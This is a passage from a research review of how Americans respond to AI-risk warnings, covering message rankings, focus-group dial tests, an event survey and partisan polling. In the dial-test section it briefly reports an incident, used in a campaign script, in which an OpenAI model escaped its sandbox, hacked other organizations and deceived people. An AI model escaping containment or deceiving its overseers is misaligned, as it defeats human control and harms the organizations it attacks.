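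The sample would have to be large. Suppose the plain warning raises concern by nine points among Democrats and four among Republicans, on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, and a frame halves this five-point polarizing effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 12,500 partisans in the two groups under comparison, or 25,000 in all four. They could reduce this by also asking about concern a week before the experiment. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones halves the total to about 12,800, slightly fewer than the 13,544 Americans in the megastudy of climate messages. A follow-up survey a month later would show whether any benefit lasts, but it would require extra participants at the start because many people would not return.

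A frame can't reduce a polarizing effect that doesn't exist, so it would make sense to begin with only the control group and the plain warning. About 3,100 partisans would be enough to detect a five-point polarizing effect. If the warning moved both parties about equally, researchers could skip testing frames against polarization and spend the money on testing party cues.

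## Message rankings, focus groups and event surveys on AI risk

Campaigners and their consultants have also tested AI warnings, usually to learn which message would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. These tests are more recent than most of the randomized experiments. But few compared people who saw a warning with similar people who didn't, so most cannot show how much a message changes opinion, or whether it changes Democrats' opinions more than Republicans'.

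### A ranking of 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors published in November 2025, contains the most detailed of these tests. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI.

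They used *best-worst scaling*, also called MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. When people rate messages one at a time, they often give them all high marks, and having to choose prevents this.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 showings, so a participant saw any given message 60/18 ≈ 3.3 times on average, and the whole sample saw it about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is

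score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

which runs from −1 to +1. A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero.

The jobs theme had the highest average score, and the children theme also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall. The abstract describes it as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was second-worst in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

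#### Why last place doesn't mean failure

The scores show which messages people prefer to the others, and say nothing about how persuasive any of them is. Suppose that each question showed the same four messages, and that everyone ranked them by how much each would move people to act. The table gives two invented cases, with the change in the share of people willing to sign a petition:

| Message | Change if all four persuade | Change if one backfires | Score in both cases |
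|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +14 points | +4 points | +1 |
| Children | +13 points | +2 points | 0 |
| Weapons | +12 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Extinction | +11 points | −6 points | −1 |

The extinction message gets the lowest possible score in both cases, though in one it is nearly as persuasive as the best message. Researchers would need a control group that saw no message to tell the cases apart.

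Comparing scores between parties is also risky because every question adds one "best" and one "worst", so the scores within any group average about zero. If Trump voters particularly disliked the messages on inequality, for example, their scores for other themes would rise. The higher score for weapons among Trump voters therefore doesn't show that a warning about weapons would persuade more of them than of Harris voters.

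Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One message about mental health, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was zero without it. Different wording might have changed the result for extinction too.

According to Cross Tabs' *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio* (2025), the progressive campaign strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio thinks that most message testing, including best-worst scaling and randomized trials, fails to reflect how people come across campaigns. Few people read four AI warnings side by side and choose between them.

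#### The terror management explanation

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the weakness of extinction messages partly to terror management. The ranking can't confirm this because the survey did not measure defensiveness. Participants may have thought that extinction is unlikely, or that signing a petition won't prevent it.

The paper offers two other psychological explanations. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic to them, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Either would also explain why extinction ranked near the bottom. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms applies to AI.

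Some of the paper's evidence fits terror management theory poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction probably also bring death to mind, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The paper also reports that online searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after news coverage of teenagers' deaths, which suggests that reminders of death do not always drive people away. Participants chose while the messages were still in front of them, which would be too early for worldview defense under the theory.

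Familiarity seems a better explanation. The paper itself uses familiarity to explain an awkward example, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. According to the paper, viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. If this is right, people can respond to a warning of mass death when they find it easy to imagine.

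#### The case for mobilization

The paper's main argument doesn't depend on terror management. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Politicians pay most attention to public opinion on issues that voters consider important. On other issues, lobbyists and officials have more influence.
2. Most people favor regulating AI, but they rank it below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.
3. Campaigns about jobs and children can make AI matter more to voters.
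4. Laws passed in response, such as mandatory safety testing, independent audits and liability for AI companies, could also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The last step is the least certain. The authors compare it to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda, but they accept that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The third step also has a problem. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore be poor at getting people to act.

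*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, describes a preregistered experiment that tested mobilization more directly. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

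The top score of 100 suggests that Social Change Lab scaled the index to the most successful harm, so the score of 14 does not mean that only 14% of readers would act. The trial also shows how much a ranking depends on which themes it includes. The American survey had no environmental theme, and jobs might not have come first if it had. Still, extinction came last in both countries, under two different methods, which is fairly good evidence that warning of it is a weak way to get the general public to sign something. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, also included an American experiment, but the essay says that no representative American study of this kind exists.

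### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which lines please or annoy them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. The company ran them in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and recommends a message in four parts:

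1. Problems people already see, including lost jobs, data centers, harm to children, loss of privacy and dehumanization.
2. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the "sandbox" meant to contain it, hacked other organizations and used deception.
3. Future catastrophes, whether people cause them with AI or AI causes them by itself.
4. Specific remedies, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

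In July, the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports that participants then stopped dismissing catastrophic risk as scaremongering, and that the complete message worked with men and women, and with liberals and conservatives.

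This is the only one of these tests designed around political differences, and its result is plausible. A technology executive's warning is persuasive only if listeners trust the executive, and conservatives may trust him less. Belief in a real event depends less on who describes it, so according to Kahan's theory it should divide people less. An event also gives everyone new evidence, which on Coppock's account should move both sides in the same direction. But replacing the executives with an incident changes the facts in the message as well as its framing, so the result is only weak evidence of what a new frame could achieve by itself.

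The evidence is thin, however. Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor any dial scores, so readers cannot judge how large the improvement was or whether conservatives and liberals responded equally. It does not name a sponsor either. Between the rounds, Engagious also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Either change could have helped, as could several more weeks of news about AI.

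The recommended order is even less certain. Engagious expected from the start that a message should begin with present harms, and it describes no group that heard about catastrophe first. Participants also heard an optimistic script about AI, but they found many of its claims hard to believe, such as miraculous gains in health and food production. The warning might not do as well against a more believable script.

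Participants' views on the remedies may be more useful than their ranking of the messages. In the July round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more open to particular measures. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce such measures competently. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men favored a binding international agreement. As in the geoengineering experiment, the proposed remedy seems to affect how people receive a warning.

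Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, which draws on five focus groups and a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, similarly claims that some wording about AI appeals to supporters of both Reform UK, on the right, and the Green Party, on the left. Five focus groups are too few to show that the wording works equally well on both.

### A survey at a Harvard book event

Some advocates prefer to state the danger of extinction directly. One of them is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who gave a talk at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

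Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, choosing from seven ranges. Among the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

The jump of 20 points makes the change look larger than it was, because the median could move only by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved further:

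| Familiarity with arguments about AI extinction | People | Chose a higher range | Chose a lower range | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An increase this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, but there was no control group, so social pressure could explain part of it. Attendees had just heard a confident speaker argue for a high number when they answered the same question again. Kestin and Soares point out that attendees who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, and take this as a sign that these attendees had really changed their beliefs. However, people eager to agree with the speaker could have given the same answers.

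The audience was also very unusual in that 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys using the same sentence, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The matched group is only half of the roughly 180 people who attended, and skeptics may have been more likely to skip the second survey. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% under that assumption and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

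The survey gives some evidence that blunt talk of extinction doesn't make newcomers deny the danger, since none of the 15 people who knew only a little lowered their estimates. But people inclined to avoid the subject probably wouldn't have attended. The survey had no questions about politics, so it can't show whether the talk would have divided Democrats and Republicans.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

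In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a 2025 pilot study in which 100 people in the United States, 20 of them his friends and family, each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. After about three minutes, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and 81% more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson did not measure anyone's concern before the reading. He asked afterwards, "Has this reading impacted your concern about catastrophic risks from AI", and offered five answers: less concerned, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Questions like this tend to exaggerate change, for several reasons:

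- Three of the five answers report an increase and only one a decrease, which suggests to participants that an increase is normal.
- People often can't remember exactly how worried they were a few minutes ago. Someone who has worried about AI for years may choose "much more concerned" simply to say that she is very concerned.
- The question makes the purpose of the study obvious, so polite participants can give the answer they think the researcher wants. Friends and family have an extra reason to do so.

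The Harvard survey illustrates how much the method can affect the result. Its attendees answered the same question before and after an event of about an hour, and 33% gave a higher estimate the second time. Among those who had known only a little, 60% did. Wilson's texts took three minutes to read and apparently moved 79% of readers. The people and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is hard to believe that a short text is that much more persuasive than an hour-long event.

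Wilson did assign the texts at random, so comparing them with each other makes more sense. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average (1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3), and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals had the lowest (1.24). The differences were not significant, but with 25 readers per text, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f) as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on concern. That statistic measures how much the averages for the four texts differ from each other, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

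### Whether to lead with extinction or everyday harms

These tests have become part of a dispute over how to campaign. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a group that tells the public about extinction risk, says he worries most about extinction but that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that jobs, children, surveillance and data centers will draw far more people to a protest.

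*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the same point by comparing a protest with a petition. About 300 people came to the largest protest ever held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while over 1,800 signed a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison isn't a fair test of the two messages, because signing a petition is easier than marching, and the residents had a local project they could realistically stop. The essay also cites a Seismic survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says this concern has held steady at about 60% in various polls. The figures probably come from different questions, so neither is good evidence that warnings of extinction have backfired.

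Advocates of speaking directly have less data but a reasonable reply. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners notice how a speaker feels about the message. If he seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they will treat the belief as shameful, and if he treats the threat as obvious and serious, they are more likely to take it seriously. Written messages in an online survey can't test this. The Harvard event is consistent with it, but there was no comparison audience that heard the same talk delivered apologetically.

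Supporters of the direct approach can also point to some successes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller, according to Persuasion. The essay against leading with extinction acknowledges that ControlAI, a campaign group, used the extinction argument to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Both successes involved selected audiences, people who chose to buy a book and politicians who could question a campaigner in person. Extinction could therefore be the right subject for a meeting with a legislator but not for a leaflet.

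Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that campaigners should build a popular movement. Transformer reports that he fears a movement that takes up everyone's concerns would drop extinction from its demands, and that popular causes such as a moratorium on data centers make poor policy. The disagreement is largely about whether concern for everyday harms carries over to catastrophic ones. None of these tests followed people for long enough to find out. The dial tests suggest that this concern may not need to carry over, because participants supported AI testing and a kill switch without worrying about catastrophe.

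Warnings about everyday harms could also divide the public. McCoy describes the underlying problem as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives", a framing that may appeal more to the left than the right. The Zika experiment showed that attaching a political theme to a danger can split people who had reacted to it in the same way. Child safety is probably less divisive, since politicians in both American parties have supported it.

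A randomized experiment could test whether the order of warnings matters. Some participants would read a paragraph on present harms followed by one on extinction, others would read the same paragraphs in reverse order, and a control group would read neither. Researchers could then compare concern and real petition signatures among Democrats and Republicans to see whether starting with present harms persuades more people or only gets a different group to listen.

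## Opinion surveys on how far Americans divide by party over AI risk

A tolerance or rationality frame can narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans only if they already disagree about AI risk. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they disagree fairly little about whether AI threatens humanity, but more about how fast the technology should advance and whether the government is doing enough about it.

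In a poll of 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, the gap between the parties has a margin of error of about seven points at 95% confidence. Weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, usually widens that margin. A five-point gap in a single poll of this size could easily be due to chance.

Several of the figures below come directly from the pollsters: Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 YouGov survey on technology, and YouGov (2026) and YouGov (2026), both on AI and from that spring. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe their own poll at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and another team of survey researchers describes its own in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats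 Win the Midterms* (2026). The other figures come from news reports. iHeart's *Poll* (2023) covers an early YouGov survey, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a Public First poll for Politico, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The table follows the pollsters' wording as closely as the published accounts allow. A positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

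| Source | Date and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | | | | | |
| iHeart | August 2023, registered voters | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, adults | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | +7 |
| Pew Research Center | June 2025, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
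| YouGov | March 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| YouGov | March–April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | The effects of AI on society will be negative | 51% | 41% | +10 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years will be negative | 41% | 36% | +5 |
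| The Blaze | September 2026, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | +11 |
| **Pace and policy** | | | | | |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025, adults | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| YouGov | May–June 2026, adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | +22 |
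| The Conversation | August 2026, 1,000 adults | Oppose building data centers in their community | 76% | 52% | +24 |
| The Blaze | September 2026, 2,064 adults | AI development should pause to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Los Angeles Times | September 2026, adults | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about +25 |

The Politico poll classified people by their 2024 vote rather than by party. This probably matters little, because in YouGov's spring survey the gap in views on AI's effects on society was ten points between Democrats and Republicans and nine between Harris and Trump voters.

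### Belief in the danger

The Politico poll is the most informative about extinction because it asked how large the risk is. According to The Blaze, 17% of both Harris and Trump voters said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. The main difference was that 26% of Harris voters called the risk significant, compared with 17% of Trump voters. Another 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters called it moderate.

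If the groups of voters were equally large, whom a person voted for would account for only about 1% of the variation in whether people saw at least a moderate risk. Nearly all of the disagreement is among people who voted for the same candidate. A campaigner who assumes Republicans are skeptical would be wrong about most of them.

Overall belief depends heavily on the question. In the Politico poll, 63% of all respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In YouGov's spring survey, 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 18% were not sure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely.

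The phrase "how concerned" in YouGov's question is ambiguous, according to a comment on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One person may answer based on how likely she thinks extinction is, while another may only mean that extinction would be terrible. This affects the measured level of concern more than the party gap, unless Democrats and Republicans tend to read the question differently.

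These beliefs also don't seem to matter much to people's political choices. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Opinions that people rarely think about may be easier for a party leader to change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's future impact on the country was 0.64. Some of that instability is measurement error, but many people evidently have no settled view.

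### Belief compared with policy

Since 2025, the partisan gap has averaged about 7 points on the questions about danger and about 17 points on those about pace and policy. These averages combine different pollsters and question wordings, so comparisons within one survey are more reliable.

Three of the surveys allow a comparison between the partisan gap on AI's dangers and the gap on policy. In the poll by Eichen and colleagues, the gap was 7 points on the threat to humanity and 12 on strict regulation. In the Politico poll, it was 11 points on the risk of destruction and 14 on a pause. The gap was wider on policy in both polls, as expected, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey gives much stronger evidence, with a gap of 5 points on whether AI's impact will be negative and 22 on whether the government has done too little.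 The difference between those two gaps is 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 27.

However, the Annenberg question asks people to judge the government's record, and a Republican is president. A Democrat may say that the government has done too little because she distrusts Donald Trump, and a Republican may defend his record while still wanting stricter rules. People's views of who is in charge can matter a lot. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. The 12-point gap on strict regulation is therefore probably a better estimate of how far the parties disagreed about policy, at least in early 2025.

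Eichen and colleagues go further and say the parties are "of one mind" on regulation, partly because party had no significant effect once they adjusted for ideology, race, education and other characteristics. Most Democrats are more liberal than most Republicans, so comparing Democrats with equally liberal Republicans removes much of what people mean by a partisan divide. The unadjusted gap is the relevant one for a campaigner, who has to persuade Republicans as they are.

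Democrats and Republicans disagree mostly about how much government action to take. Majorities of both parties supported strict regulation in 2025. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports an earlier Politico survey in which only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

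### Competition with China

People who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about slowing it down, partly because of competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China and growing the economy highly important goals for AI policy, while Democrats were more likely to say this about limiting environmental harm.

The parties differ less in how they expect AI to affect that competition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 5% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans thought AI would have a positive impact on U.S. competition with China, while 47% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expected a negative one. The question is hard to interpret because a "negative impact" could mean that America will fall behind or that the rivalry will become more dangerous.

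Answers about the trade-off between speed and caution depend on how pollsters describe it. When Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans and conservatives were more likely than others to choose speed, but most of them still chose caution. In September 2026, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Americans were split. Opinion may have changed in the nine months between the polls, but the wording also differed. Fox attached no downside to careful development, while Politico said that slowing down could mean falling behind.

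The headline of Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, overstates the Politico results. The poll shows that Trump voters are especially likely to prioritize America's lead, but not that fear of China causes their views on regulation. Someone who already dislikes regulation may mention China to justify that view. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people to read that China had agreed to the same limits, then measuring whether the party gap narrowed.

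### Whether the parties are moving apart

Polls that repeat the same question give the best evidence of a trend. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI. Among Democrats, the share who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell nine points between 2023 and 2025 to 50%, which implies about 59% in 2023. The share was therefore about 13 points higher among Republicans in 2023 and one point higher among Democrats in 2025.

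Pew reported in its headline that the parties were equally concerned, which was true in June 2025, but that may have been only a moment in a shift as Democrats overtook Republicans. Later results fit a continuing shift, since Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every question about danger in the table's 2026 polls. Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by seven points in two years, and by ten among Democrats. Answers to questions about extinction shifted the same way, from slightly more belief among Republicans in 2023 to more among Democrats in 2025 and 2026, though no two pollsters used the same wording.

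The Annenberg surveys found no further widening in the first half of 2026:

| Answer | Democrats, February–March | Republicans, February–March | Gap | Democrats, June–July | Republicans, June–July | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the U.S. will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| The government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 39% | 18 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

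All three gaps shrank slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. Nearly everyone in the summer survey had also taken part in the spring one, so a large change is less likely to have gone undetected than it would be with two separate samples.

Division over the pace of AI may have grown after that. At the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. By September, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between a five-point gap and one of about 25 points. But the two organizations recruit respondents separately and used somewhat different wording, so their methods may account for some of the difference. A second AP-NORC poll with the same question would be much better evidence than any comparison with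 YouGov.

Concern about extinction has not risen steadily among the public as a whole either. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 adults, 46% were concerned. On the same question, the share was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and 45% in spring 2026. YouGov had already reported an increase during 2025. AI systems kept improving throughout this period, so progress in the technology does not translate directly into fear of extinction.

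### Party leaders and latent divisions

Party leaders were slow to take sides on AI. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in parties' platforms or social media posts in either the United States or Europe. They suggest that politicians look for issues that mobilize voters, and may have thought it too early to take a position on a technology with such uncertain effects. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but 17 Republican governors opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's tax and spending bill, according to Eichen and colleagues.

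Politicians' positions were clearer by late 2026. Trump opposed slowing AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence, which Trump rejected. These leaders disagree about what to do, and the public is also more divided by party over policy than over beliefs about the risk. This fits the theory that voters take cues from their party's leaders, but politicians may equally have adopted positions their voters already held.

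Data centers became an issue in the midterm campaign, though voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that Democrats united against data centers about a year before the election, while Trump continued to support them. In Texas, two leading Republicans, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, abruptly changed their views as opposition grew, and both lost their races. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, 23% called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that large majorities opposed building them.

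Republican voters did not simply follow Trump's endorsement of data centers. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. If his endorsement had determined Republicans' opinion, their opposition should have risen much less or fallen. The pattern looks more like parallel updating, but it isn't a clean test because Republican politicians other than Trump were turning against data centers.

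The election results are weaker evidence of fear of a catastrophe. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to The Conversation, although Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the 40 were in Ohio. When the researchers in The Conversation asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% mentioned their quality of life, and only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. People who opposed data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates even after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology, but that does not show that the issue persuaded anyone to support them.

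Polls have produced conflicting results on which party the public trusts more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

Answers change when surveys let people reject both parties. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and about four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither on the issue. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A warning that attacked the government's inaction might therefore appeal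 to people in both parties if it did not blame only one of them.

Some researchers expect a larger split. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarizes a study in Public Opinion Quarterly by Sophie Borwein and four colleagues, who asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They used latent class analysis, which groups people by patterns in their answers, and found four sets of beliefs. Some people expected AI to help workers and lower prices, and they preferred retraining and other help for workers who have to adapt. Others expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers, and they tended to support policies that would delay or prevent job losses.

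The groups partly matched existing political preferences, and the researchers conclude that politicians could exploit the division. This is a reasonable warning about AI and the economy, but its relevance to extinction is less certain because the researchers did not ask about extinction. Someone can expect AI to raise wages and still fear losing control of it. Dolan also writes that voters tend to adopt their leaders' views, but one survey can't show who influenced whom. If leaders had said little, people may have drawn on their general views about markets and regulation, much as Kahan's participants did when they first read about nanotechnology.

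### Evidence from Germany and Italy

Comparable party figures on catastrophic risk are hard to find outside the United States, but the late-2024 survey by Battiston and colleagues covered worries about jobs in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group, which had about 1,100 people per country, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The results were similar in all three countries, despite their different party systems and labor laws.

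This suggests that concern about AI does not depend on America's two-party conflict. It doesn't show whether German or Italian parties are further apart or closer together than American ones, since countries with the same average can have very different internal divisions.

### Why a trend cannot show what a message did

None of these polls can show that warnings about AI moved the parties apart. Suppose that half of each party is worried, and a widely read warning raises that share by ten points in both. Suppose also that Trump dismisses the danger in the same month, and worry among Republicans falls by ten points. The next poll would find 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans worried, the same result as if the warning had persuaded only Democrats. An experiment could separate the two explanations by including a control group that saw no warning, but these polls have no such group.

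Public First interviewed people for Politico in September, just after several current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone, and after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Trump was also arguing against a slowdown, and the midterm campaign was under way. Any of these could have affected the answers, and they may have affected Democrats and Republicans differently.

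Party membership also changes. If 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI and ten of the worried ones become independents, 40 of the remaining 90 are worried, or 44%. The share of Republicans who are worried has fallen by about six points, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a change in opinion by surveying the same people again and keeping them in their original party groups.

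Even if researchers interviewed people repeatedly and recorded which warnings each person had seen, they still would not establish the cause, because people who are becoming worried about AI are more likely to look for articles about its dangers.

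## Whether experimental effects reach the public

Experiments can show what effect a warning had, which polls can't, but only under unusual conditions. Participants have agreed to take part, usually read the whole message, and answer questions about it minutes later. People who come across the same warning online can scroll past it, forget it within a week, or hear a politician they trust call its author a fraud. All of this shrinks the warning's effect, possibly more in one party than in the other, so a warning that moved both parties equally in an experiment could still divide the public.

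### Paid online participants

Many survey experiments use people who answer questionnaires online for money and who differ from the rest of the population in age, education and politics. For average effects, this matters less than one might expect. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 experiments on mostly nationally representative American samples with repeats of them on Mechanical Turk, using 101,745 responses. They estimated each experiment's effect separately for Democrats, Republicans, liberals, conservatives and a dozen other groups. Of 393 comparisons between the two versions, 59 showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some were probably real, but no group moved significantly in one direction in one sample and significantly in the opposite direction in the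 other.

Experimental effects in the national samples closely matched those on Mechanical Turk for members of both parties. The match was weakest for liberals, conservatives and people who had been to graduate school, whose responses were roughly three quarters as large in the national samples.

The researchers' explanation is that most groups respond to a given message in much the same way, so it makes little difference who is in the sample. This supports using online samples to test whether a warning works on average, but it is less helpful for studying polarization. Within a single experiment, the groups that responded most strongly in the national sample were mostly not the ones that did so online, as one would expect if the apparent differences between groups were largely noise. A partisan difference found in one survey of AI warnings may therefore not reappear in the next. Samples also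 seem to match less well when a message does affect groups differently. One comparison of treatments that researchers expected to affect groups differently found a correlation of only 0.41 between samples, while other comparisons found 0.75 and 0.85.

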